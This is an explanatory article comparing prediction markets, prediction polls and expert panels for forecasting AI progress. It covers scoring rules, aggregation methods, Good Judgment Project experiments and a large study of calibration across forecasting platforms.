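# Prediction polls, prediction markets and expert panels for forecasting AI progress

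## How markets, polls and panels produce a probability

A forecast of AI progress gives the probability that AI systems will reach some capability by some date. The three main sources of such forecasts are prediction markets, prediction polls and expert panels. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly, organisers score them for accuracy, and a formula combines the answers into one forecast. For an expert panel, organisers choose people who know the subject and survey them in rounds.

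Prediction markets, prediction polls and expert panels all use numbers because nobody can mark a vaguely worded forecast right or wrong. Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who has studied forecasting for decades, told a conference in June 2026 that experts like to hedge with phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which he said could mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

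A single question can show how markets, polls and panels differ: will an AI score at least 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026? FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored, made up of original research-level mathematics problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page by Epoch AI, the research organisation that made the benchmark, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The question also needs resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding how it came out. That decision is called the question's resolution.

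### The market

Polymarket, an online exchange, opened a contract on this question in November 2025. Under the rules in Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* (2025), a "Yes" share pays $1 if an AI reaches 90% by 31 December 2026 and nothing otherwise. A "No" share pays the reverse. In May 2026 a "Yes" share cost 23 cents.

People read a share's price as a probability because only a trader whose own estimate matches it has no reason to buy or sell. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the event happens is priced at 30 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 40% values the share at 40 cents (0.40 × $1) and expects to make 10 cents by buying it, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes the chance is 20% values it at 20 cents and expects to gain by selling it, or by buying No at 70 cents, which pushes the price down.

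In a continuous double auction, the simplest kind of exchange, buyers and sellers post the prices they will accept, and a trade happens whenever two offers meet. On some other exchanges, people trade with an automated partner instead. Either way, people who stake more have more influence on the price. Pavel Atanasov, a decision psychologist, points out in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that this should reward skill, since good forecasters earn money and so gain influence. But traders must judge when they know more than the people on the other side, and Atanasov found that they often misjudge when to bet large or small. In a thin market, one with few traders or little money, a single misjudged bet can move the price a long way.

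### The poll

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 293 people forecast a closely related question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved No. Participants in such a poll enter a probability, say 15%, without having to buy anything, and may change it whenever news arrives. Organisers often score the forecast that stood on each day and average the daily scores, which rewards people for being right early.

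Participants can also give reasons. On the Metaculus question, they listed a recent score of 49% as raising the likelihood and a suspected error rate of about 10% in the problems as lowering it. A market price comes without reasons, so someone who sees it fall from 30 cents to 23 has to guess why traders sold.

### The panel

The main standing panel on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The organisers recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, using citation counts, conference papers and employers to decide whom to invite (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About once a month, the panellists receive five or six questions with background data and resolution criteria, and they answer with numerical forecasts and written reasons. The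 organisers pay them for taking part and award prizes for accuracy.

For the FrontierMath question, the panel's experts instead forecast the highest score any AI would have reached by given dates. Each expert gave three estimates: a low one with a 25% chance that the true score would fall below it, a middle one that the true score was equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one with a 25% chance that the true score would exceed it. The median expert's middle estimate for 2030 was a score of 75%, and about 23% of the experts gave a middle estimate of 90% or more.

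Polymarket's 23 cents is a probability that an AI reaches 90% by the end of 2026, while the panel's 23% is the share of experts who thought a score of 90% by 2030 at least as likely as not. An expert whose middle estimate was 80% may still have seen a fair chance of 90%, but the share doesn't count that chance. To get a probability from such answers, an analyst fits a curve to each expert's three numbers, finds how much of it lies above 90%, and averages the results. Murphy and colleagues pool their experts' curves in a similar way, but caution that fitting them requires an assumption about the extremes, where the experts gave no numbers.

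Either experts or amateurs can answer surveys or trade in markets. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) treats the type of crowd and the type of system as separate choices for a manager, and the expert panel uses a scoring method taken from polls. The same people can also both trade and answer surveys. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), Dana, Atanasov and colleagues had participants trade on geopolitical events and also state their beliefs directly.

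### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)², averaged over questions

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 that an AI will reach the target, and another gives 0.6. If an AI reaches it, the first scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If none does, they score 0.81 and 0.36. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 each time, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for judging whether a forecaster does better than a coin flip.

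Some studies use a two-sided version of the scale, which adds the squared gap for "it happens" to the squared gap for "it does not happen". This doubles every score, so the forecasts above score 0.02 and 0.32, the coin flip scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 2. A 0.30 in one study may therefore mean the same accuracy as a 0.15 in another, and scores can be compared directly only if both studies use the same version.

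The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms it is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for anything else, though some organisers flip the sign or rescale it. It differs from the Brier score mostly at the extremes:

| Probability stated | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Log if it happens | Log if it does not |
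|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

If an event doesn't happen, the penalty for a forecast of 0.99 is about a fifth larger than for 0.9 under the Brier score and twice as large under the log score. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

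What recommends both scores is that a forecaster does best, on average, by stating exactly what they believe. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If someone believes the chance is q and states p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't affect the last term, and the squared term is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for forecasting 70%, 0.25 for 90%, and 0.30 for 100%. Scoring the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it would reward exaggeration, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% but only 0.30 for 100%.

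The guarantee applies only to forecasters who want a good average score. If a contest pays only the top few places out of hundreds, someone in the middle of the ranking may do better to gamble on extreme answers. Markets also encourage honesty, because traders who act on a number they do not believe expect to lose money. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) analysed a tournament in which organisers ranked traders by earnings and poll forecasters by Brier score.

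### Combining the answers

In a market, trading combines people's opinions. Polls and panels need a formula to do this, and the choice of formula can noticeably change the result. Suppose five people answer the FrontierMath question with 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 90%. The mean is 35%. The median, the middle answer, is 25%, and it would stay at 25% if the highest forecaster moved from 90% to 40%. Murphy and colleagues note that a plain median performs well in many settings, despite a large literature on more sophisticated methods.

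Weighting forecasts by past accuracy can give a very different figure. If the person at 90% has by far the best record and the organisers count that answer four times, the average becomes 56%. According to Atanasov in Scientific American, a track record of about twenty questions was enough to make such weights useful, and the way people revised was also informative, because accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and in small steps.

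Organisers can also give recent forecasts more weight. Suppose the 90% forecast was made yesterday, after a new model's release, while the other four are three months old and have not been revisited. If a forecast's weight halves every month, each old forecast counts one-eighth as much as the new one, and the weighted average is 67%. The same five forecasts can therefore produce 25%, 35%, 56% or 67%, so a report that "forecasters say" one of these is incomplete unless it also gives the method.

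A further adjustment, extremising, pushes the average away from 50%. One way to do this is to square the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An average of 70% has odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Squaring gives 5.44, which converts back to a probability of about 84%. Under the same rule, an average of 30% falls to about 16%, and an average of 50% does not change.

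Moving an average forecast further from 50% is sometimes exactly right. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%. Someone who saw both pieces would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33, and arrive at 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, because each forecaster was rightly cautious about what they had not seen, and averaging preserves that caution. Murphy and colleagues cite a related mathematical result that an average of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated.

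The argument depends on forecasters knowing different things. If they all read the same announcement, they share one piece of evidence, and squaring the odds counts it twice. In practice, analysts decide how far to push the average by checking how earlier averages turned out, which requires a set of resolved questions. Atanasov and colleagues combined this kind of recalibration with weights for recency and accuracy, and how well polls did against markets in their tournament depended on whether the polls were adjusted this way.

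### Calibration and telling events apart

Tetlock summarized good forecasting at the June conference as resting on two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability will occur. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and a forecaster can have either property without the other.

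Suppose three people forecast the same hundred questions, fifty of which resolve Yes. Ana answers 50% to all of them. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless because they don't separate likely events from unlikely ones, and her Brier score is 0.25. Ben sorts the questions into two piles of fifty. He gives 80% to one pile, where forty events happen, and 20% to the other, where ten do. He is as well calibrated as Ana and gets a better score of 0.16. Cleo sorts the questions into the same piles but answers 60% and 40%. She separates the events as well as Ben does, but her probabilities are too close to 50%, so she scores 0.20. Extremising, which moves probabilities away from 50%, would fix Cleo's forecasts because she has already sorted the questions, but no formula can fix Ana's because she gives every question the same probability.

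One outcome is therefore weak evidence about calibration. If Polymarket's contract resolves Yes, the May price of 23 cents will have a Brier score of 0.59, which is poor, but events with a 23% chance should still happen about once in every four or five tries. To test whether events that a source gives a 23% chance happen about 23% of the time, someone has to collect dozens of questions on which it gave roughly that probability and count how many resolved Yes.

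### What makes AI milestones hard

Collecting those dozens of questions about AI is slow, partly because of lead time, the gap between a forecast and its question's resolution. The expert panel's questions cover 2030 and 2040, so nobody can score the answers for years. Murphy and colleagues plan to check whether people who do well on short-term questions also have distinctive long-run views. That would help, though people who are good at one-year questions may not be good at fifteen-year ones.

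Long waits also distort market prices. If savings earn 4% a year, a dollar due in five years is worth about 82 cents today. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, a trader who is certain of Yes has no reason to pay more than that, so the price understates what the trader believes. Panels are slow to update because people revise their forecasts only when asked again. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel first returned to one of its summer 2025 questions in its eighth survey round.

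Precedents are also scarce. A forecaster asked whether a government will fall can count how often similar governments have fallen. But when the panel asked in 2025 whether AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, people had solved only one since the list appeared in 2000, and without AI. When precedents are scarce, forecasters tend to extend a trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster (someone with a record of high accuracy in past tournaments) forecasts self-driving cars' share of ride-hailing trips. He starts from 2.2% in 2027, roughly doubles it each year and reaches 17.3% in 2030. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027. The superforecaster adds that a single year without growth, for example after an accident and a regulatory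 backlash, would change his forecast dramatically.

Definitions also change while a question is open. Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, seven months after the Polymarket contract opened, because it had found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and dropped 12, leaving 338. The Metaculus forecasters who worried about a 10% error rate had underestimated the problem. Errors in the answer key can keep an AI from scoring 90% even if it gets the mathematics right, and correcting them can raise a model's score with no change to the model.

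By mid-September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, held the record on the mathematics index in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on Tier 4 of the new version of FrontierMath as 97.6%. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark but has only 43 problems, against 295 in the other tiers. Polymarket's rules refer to "the FrontierMath Exam" without specifying a tier or version. They make Epoch AI the primary source but also allow a consensus of credible reporting. Anyone who bought at 23 cents in May was therefore betting on both AI progress and how somebody would later interpret that phrase. A question writer can avoid this by tying the question to the original version, but the resolver may then have to rely on problems that the benchmark's makers have withdrawn.

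## The Good Judgment Project: markets and polls compared by experiment

The first large experiment to compare prediction polls with a prediction market took place in a forecasting tournament about world politics. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Over four seasons of about nine months each, the teams forecast about 500 questions. These included whether Angela Merkel would win Germany's next election, whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test by March 2014, and whether work on the Lamu oil pipeline would begin before May 2014.

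The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers worked on it there. The project recruited thousands of volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and blogs. Volunteers needed a university degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Anyone who forecast at least 25 questions in a season received a gift certificate, worth $150 at first and $250 later, regardless of accuracy. Accurate forecasters earned a place on a leaderboard, and the top 2% became superforecasters.

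The project had enough volunteers to assign people to markets or polls at random. Comparisons of existing markets with existing polls can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of who takes part, because people who choose to trade may also know more. The project measured accuracy on the two-sided Brier scale, on which answering 50% to every question scores 0.5.

### Polls against a market

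*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covers forecasts of 261 events by more than 2,400 participants over two seasons. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the organisers randomly assigned people to trade in a market, answer a poll alone, or answer a poll in a team of up to 15. The comparison leaves out superforecasters because they worked separately. Each trader started with $10,000 in play money and traded with other traders through a continuous double auction. Members of poll teams could discuss the questions but gave their own probabilities.

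In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The polls were more accurate than the market when the researchers weighted the team forecasts by recency and past accuracy and recalibrated the result. Atanasov wrote in Scientific American that the polls made 10–20% fewer errors. The market scored 0.245 in the second season, according to *Crowd Prediction Systems*, so an improvement of that size would mean a score of roughly 0.20 to 0.22.

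The clearest breakdown of what each statistical step contributes comes from Dana and colleagues, who applied the same method to probabilities that traders stated during the third season of the tournament:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| With more weight for accurate forecasters | 0.217 |
| With extremising as well | 0.210 |
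| Market price | 0.227 |

Discarding old forecasts produced almost half of the improvement, weighting nearly as much, and extremising about a tenth, though the shares might differ if the steps came in another order. To weight forecasters, the method scored each person's past accuracy between 0.1 and 1 and raised the score to the fourth power, so the best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst. The researchers chose these settings using an earlier season's data, so they did not fit the method to the answers it was tested on.

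After the first step, the stated probabilities still did worse than the market, at 0.249 against 0.227. They did better than the market only when the researchers used track records. A new poll has no track records to use, so this result alone doesn't show that it would beat a market.

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, the polls had their largest advantage over the market at the beginning of long questions. In the last few weeks before resolution, team polls and the market were about equally accurate.

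The project also tested a remedy for thin markets. In the third season it ran a second market with an automated market maker designed by the economist Robin Hanson. The market maker is always willing to buy or sell, so traders never have to wait for someone to take the other side. It sets the price of a Yes share, which pays $100 if the event happens, by the formula

Yes price = $100 × e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

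Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares that traders have bought, and b controls how far each purchase moves the price. The project set b at 250. When trading opens, Y and N are both zero and the price is $50. If someone then buys 100 Yes shares, the price rises to $59.87.

The organisers randomly assigned 664 people to the double auction and 679 to the market maker. Over 147 questions, the market maker's prices scored 0.211 and the auction's scored 0.245. Both markets attracted similar numbers of traders, typically 70 to 80 per question. The auction did worst relative to the market maker on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's trading period, although the correlation with the number of traders was weak (0.17).

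Changing the type of market therefore cut the score by 14%, about as much as replacing the auction with a well-combined team poll did. The polls did better partly because the auction works badly with few traders.

Teamwork is another possible explanation. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Research summary prediction polling* points out that some poll forecasters worked in teams, but no traders did. Team members could share news and question each other's reasoning, so the results don't show how much of the teams' advantage came from stating probabilities instead of trading.

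### Asking traders what they believed

Dana and colleagues removed this difference by getting both kinds of forecast from the same people. They studied 535 volunteers whom the project had randomly assigned to its market. Before traders could place an order, they had to state the probability of the event on a scale from 0 to 100. The data cover about 37,000 completed orders on 113 yes-or-no questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days.

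The traders had no financial reason to state their probabilities carefully, so the researchers checked the probabilities against their trading. Someone who offers $65 for a share that pays $100 if an event happens, but gives the event a 45% chance, expects to lose $20. Only 16% of orders implied an expected loss, often when traders were closing an earlier bet. Traders who stated more accurate probabilities also tended to earn more in the market (correlation 0.55).

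The combined beliefs scored 0.210 and the prices 0.227, equivalent to giving the correct answer probabilities of 67.6% and 66.3%. Dana and colleagues describe the difference as a 12% reduction, although the two scores differ by only about 7%. The difference was not statistically significant. If the methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time.

A plain average of the combined beliefs and the price also scored 0.210. It did better than the price alone on 85% of the questions, a statistically significant improvement. Asking traders for their beliefs therefore added information to the price, even though in theory their trades should already reflect everything they know. But the average was no more accurate overall than the combined beliefs alone, so on this evidence, someone who already has a good poll has little reason to add a market.

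The beliefs were most useful when a question was far from resolution or when buyers and sellers disagreed widely about the price. Dana and colleagues estimated the relationship as

price's score − beliefs' score = −0.042 + 0.197 × spread + 0.014 × months remaining

The spread is the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, as a fraction of the payout. A positive result means that the beliefs were more accurate than the prices. With no spread, by the formula, prices are more accurate in the last three months before resolution and beliefs are more accurate earlier. With a spread of $10 on a $100 share, the switch comes about seven weeks before resolution.

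In the first half of a question's life, the beliefs were more accurate than the prices, scoring 0.232 against 0.271. In the second half, the prices were slightly ahead, at 0.185 to 0.191. The researchers considered two explanations for the market's slow start, but neither fits well and the cause remains unclear. One is that traders were unwilling to tie up money. That would push prices away from the true probabilities even if the market ranked events correctly, but the beliefs' main early advantage was in discrimination, the ability to tell events that happen from those that don't. The other is that informed traders couldn't find anyone to trade with, which left their information out of the price. But adding the beliefs of people whose orders went unfilled did not improve the combined forecast.

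An organiser could get much of the benefit by asking for probabilities only early in each question. In a simulation that used beliefs for only the first 30 days, averaging beliefs and prices gave about half of the full improvement over prices alone, with a score of 0.218.

People saw the current price and the best offers before stating these beliefs, so a trader who knew nothing about the Lamu pipeline could give an answer close to the price. The experiment shows that a market operator gains by asking traders what they think. It doesn't show whether a poll could replace the market, because it didn't measure how accurate the same people would have been with no market to look at.

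### Choosing the forecasters

By the fourth season, the project had enough superforecasters to run both systems with them. *Crowd Prediction Systems* compares 122 superforecasters in a market with 139 in team polls, alongside 404 ordinary traders and 430 ordinary members of poll teams. Both markets used Hanson's market maker, and the polls used the full statistical method. The four groups forecast the same 136 questions, with these Brier scores:

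| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Who made the forecasts mattered more than whether they traded in a market or answered a poll. Using superforecasters improved the score by about 0.045, or 21%. Using a poll instead of a market improved it by about 0.015, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Choosing skilled forecasters also mattered more than the statistical method used to combine their answers. A simple average of the superforecasters' poll answers scored 0.166 (lower is better), while the full method scored 0.203 with three times as many ordinary forecasters. Even two superforecaster teams (24 to 28 people) averaged 0.176. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from better discrimination, since ordinary crowds were about as well calibrated.

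Part of the remaining gap between the superforecasters' poll and their market is easy to close. The researchers had extremised the poll but not the prices. When they applied the same adjustment to the prices, with a strength that also worked best on the previous season's market, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. (Extremising did not help the prices that Dana and colleagues studied, so it isn't a safe rule for every market.)

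The superforecasters were not randomly assigned to the two systems. Of the 107 who were already active, 85 chose polls, while all 82 who had qualified by trading went into the market. The researchers think this may have helped the polls slightly, but they calculate that relative scores would have had to shift by about 25% for the market to have a statistically significant lead.

Superforecasters were also unusually committed. On average they answered more than 70% of the questions and made more than five forecasts on each. A company that picks its best 25 forecasters but gives them no time to follow the news shouldn't expect the same results.

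Polls identified skill more consistently than markets. Ordinary forecasters' ranks in one season correlated with their ranks in the next at 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large, lucky bet can raise a trader's rank. However, the market identified the very best forecasters just as well as polls did. When the project moved its best traders into superforecaster poll teams, they were as accurate as the newcomers who had qualified through polls, though only 21 traders moved.

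Penn Today reports the widely repeated claim that superforecasters' combined forecasts beat those of the intelligence community by about 30%. That comparison involved different systems as well as different people, because the intelligence analysts forecast in an internal prediction market while the superforecasters answered polls. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

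In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, Robin Hanson accepts that an elite crowd makes sense for a manager who has a large pool of forecasters and a subordinate who can be trusted to select among them. He worries more about public markets on policy, law or science, where interested groups would have a reason to influence who counts as elite. For those markets, he recommends letting as many people trade as possible, even though the tournament suggests that this makes forecasts somewhat less accurate.

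### How accurate forecasters revise

Track records take time to build, so the project looked for earlier signs of skill. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 people revised their forecasts on 481 questions. Each person answered the polls alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts.

The researchers measured each forecaster's update frequency, update magnitude and confirmation rate. Suppose a forecaster starts at 25%, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. Her update frequency is three, because she gave three different forecasts, including the initial one. Her update magnitude is 28 percentage points, the average of a 20-point rise and a 36-point fall. Her confirmation rate is 25%, because one of her four entries repeated the previous one.

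The average person gave two forecasts per question and changed their forecast by 20 points when revising it. Superforecasters, whom the researchers analysed separately, gave 5.1 forecasts and changed them by 11 points. The researchers randomly split each person's questions in half, measured forecasting habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits.

People who made small, frequent revisions were the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.292, and those who made large, infrequent revisions were the least accurate, at 0.432. Large, frequent revisions scored 0.374, and small, infrequent ones scored 0.394. Repeating an earlier forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy, which is surprising if people repeat a forecast after checking the news and finding nothing new. The researchers suggest that deciding whether to revise and deciding how much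 to revise are separate habits.

Forecasters who made small revisions were already more accurate in their first forecasts. Someone who starts at 15% on an event that never happens has less to correct than someone who starts at 60%. Small revisions were largely a sign of a good starting point, so the evidence doesn't support advising forecasters to make smaller ones.

By contrast, people who revised often were no more accurate than others at first but much more accurate by their last forecast. This fits the idea that following the news and revising improves accuracy. But people chose how often to revise, and frequent revisers also knew more about politics and clicked on more news links.

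Atanasov and colleagues then recalculated each person's forecasts as if every revision had been smaller or larger. Shrinking revisions by 30%, for example, would turn the sequence 25%, 45%, 9% into 25%, 39%, 14%. Shrinking everyone's revisions made the final forecasts up to 4% less accurate, while enlarging them by 20–30% improved accuracy by just 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

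A test based on probability theory gives a different result. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, the squared changes in them, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 50%, the expected total is 0.25. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, down to 30% and then to 0 when the event fails to happen has a total of 0.43. A single high total proves nothing, but an average that stays too high means that the forecaster's probabilities move too much. People who made large revisions exceeded the expected total by 0.074 on average, and people who made small ones by only 0.006.

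Forecasters who made large revisions moved around too much, yet most people's final forecasts would have been better if they had moved further. Both can be true because the first finding comes from a test that counts every swing, including those later reversed, and the second from a test that scores only the final forecast. Neither finding supports telling forecasters in general to move less.

In one relevant randomised experiment, the project gave about half of its participants an hour of training in using base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts. Training improved accuracy by 8–10%, and trained participants' revisions were about 12% smaller. In a statistical analysis, Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of training's benefit to the smaller revisions, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 55%.

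That analysis can't settle the causal question either, because the project randomised training, not the size of revisions. Training in base rates might have improved people's first forecasts, which would have improved their scores and left them less to revise. The training didn't include advice to make small revisions, and the researchers warn against reading their results as such advice. Revision habits are more useful for identifying good forecasters before their questions resolve, though past accuracy is a much stronger guide when it is known.

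### From world politics to AI

Half of the tournament's questions resolved within 82 days, and only a quarter took longer than 153. Many questions about AI take several years to resolve, and the relationship that Dana and colleagues found can't simply continue that far. At 48 months with no spread, their formula gives beliefs an advantage of 0.63, which is more than the market's entire score of 0.227. It is reasonable to expect thin markets to struggle with long-range questions about AI, but this tournament doesn't show how much.

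Long lead times also make it harder to use accuracy weights and extremising, some of the most useful methods for improving polls, because both depend on resolved questions. People can build a track record on short AI questions or on geopolitics, but applying it to forecasts about AI in 2030 assumes that the skill carries over. An organiser without resolved questions can still discard old forecasts, but in the third season the traders' stated beliefs were less accurate than the market when that was the only adjustment.

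The status quo also held in 77% of the tournament questions for which the researchers could identify one. Most of these questions asked whether something would change by a deadline, so a forecaster could do well by starting with a low probability of change and lowering it as the deadline approached. That is poor training for forecasting a benchmark on which scores rise every few months, where the natural starting assumption is that the trend will continue.

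Small revisions may be a weaker sign of skill on AI questions for the same reason. On questions where the status quo held and timing mattered, people who made smaller revisions were clearly more accurate. On the remaining questions, the link was about a third as strong and no longer statistically significant, although fewer people had answered enough of them to be included. Atanasov and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply where a single announcement often transforms the outlook, as in drug trials. A new AI model can change the outlook for a benchmark question just as much. If its developer reports a score just below the target, a forecaster may be right to move from 20% to 80% in a day.

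Supporters of prediction markets raise a more basic objection, that the traders had nothing to lose. Seer's *An article shows a method over performing prediction market*, published by a prediction-market project, argues that Dana and colleagues did not study a real prediction market. It adds that the organisers could easily have made it one, since they were already giving participants $250.

Money could matter because it gives people a reason to do research, attracts professionals and drives out those who keep losing. The tournament's market had hundreds of traders, while a large exchange might have thousands. Atanasov wrote in Scientific American that nobody knew whether large real-money incentives among thousands of forecasters would let markets catch up with polls. But polls could benefit from money as well. The project did not pay its poll forecasters for accuracy either, so the comparison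 was fair, but it doesn't show how the two methods would compare with more at stake.

The limited evidence on play money gives the objection little support. In a comment reproduced by Econlib (2017), Emile Servan-Schreiber, a co-author of *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, argued that very little data shows real-money markets forecasting better. In his view, play money has an advantage because people can become rich in it only by having been right, whereas a wealthy newcomer to a real-money market can move the price without any record of accuracy. An opinion article in Jewish World Review compares the play-money market Hypermind with two real-money exchanges, PredictIt and Betfair. Hypermind was the most accurate in all four cases, by an average of 16% and 17%, but four cases are very few.

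Real money does not guarantee an active market in the questions that matter to AI forecasters. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), written by a self-described optimist about prediction markets, argues that more bettors make markets more accurate. But it reports that about 90% of trading on Kalshi, one of the largest exchanges, is on sports. A real-money contract on an AI benchmark can still attract fewer traders than the play-money auction in which the Good Judgment Project's volunteers bet on the Lamu pipeline.

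## One million resolved forecasts on four platforms

The Good Judgment Project compared markets and polls on a few hundred questions. Public forecasting sites have since resolved far more questions. In October 2026, PNAS published an analysis of 1,014,122 forecasts from four of these sites by a team led by Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University. Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money exchanges, Manifold is a play-money market, and Metaculus runs prediction polls. The data cover ten years, 12 subject areas and lead times from a few hours to several years, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language news report *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026).

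Each platform chose its own questions and attracted its own users, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of the questions and the crowd. Its main purpose was to test calibration, and overall, events forecast at p% happened about p% of the time.

The forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate as the deadline approached, mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen (discrimination). This fits the Good Judgment Project's finding that its market's early weakness was in discrimination. But a quarter of the way through a four-day contract is three days before the deadline, so the calibration result doesn't show that forecasts made years ahead are well calibrated.

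The preprint *The knowability of the future* draws the larger conclusion that people may be able to know the future, in a statistical sense, earlier and more broadly than is often assumed. Early calibration is weak evidence for this, because traders who know only how often a type of contract resolves Yes can be well calibrated by pricing every contract of that type at that rate.

Well-calibrated forecasts can still miss badly. On the eve of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning, but David Crowley won. Grigera Naón (2026) notes in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that the prices agreed with traditional opinion polls. One miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. The two exchanges probably relied on much the same information, so their agreement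 added little reason for confidence.

### Why technology forecasts may be too high

Calibration was worse in some subjects than in others. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. NEWSru.co.il gives the direction of these biases but not their size, so a reader who sees a technology contract at 30 cents can't tell whether to lower the probability to 29% or 20%.

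The report also does not separate AI from other technology questions. The technology category could include phone releases, rocket launches and social media statistics as well as AI, so its average bias could come mostly from the questions about rockets. Lowering every AI forecast on this evidence would be a mistake, especially since forecasters in early contests on AI benchmarks underestimated the scores.

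Differences in how the questions are structured might explain why crowds overestimate technology events and underestimate benchmark scores, though this explanation is untested. Technology questions often ask whether a company will launch something by a given date. Several things have to go right, and a delay of one day can turn a Yes into a No. If a launch depends on three independent steps that each have an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all three do is 51%. People who see that each step is going well may give the launch too high a probability.

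Benchmark questions are usually about a quantity that is rising, often the best score by any AI, in which case only one of many attempts has to succeed. If five companies each have an independent 30% chance of passing a certain score, the chance that at least one passes it is 83%. A forecaster who thinks only about the current leader will give far too low a probability. Real companies share methods and face the same obstacles, so the true figure would be lower than 83%. Forecasters may also expect a trend to slow sooner than it does.

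Researchers could test this explanation by separating contracts about launches from contracts about benchmark scores. If it is right, prices should be too high for launches and too low for benchmarks, even when both are yes-or-no contracts on the same exchange.

Interest rates could also contribute. If savings earn 4%, a No share that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth only about 96 cents today, so traders have no financial reason to push the Yes price below about 4 cents unless the exchange pays interest. Prices on real-money markets would therefore overstate the probability of unlikely events in any subject, especially at long lead times.

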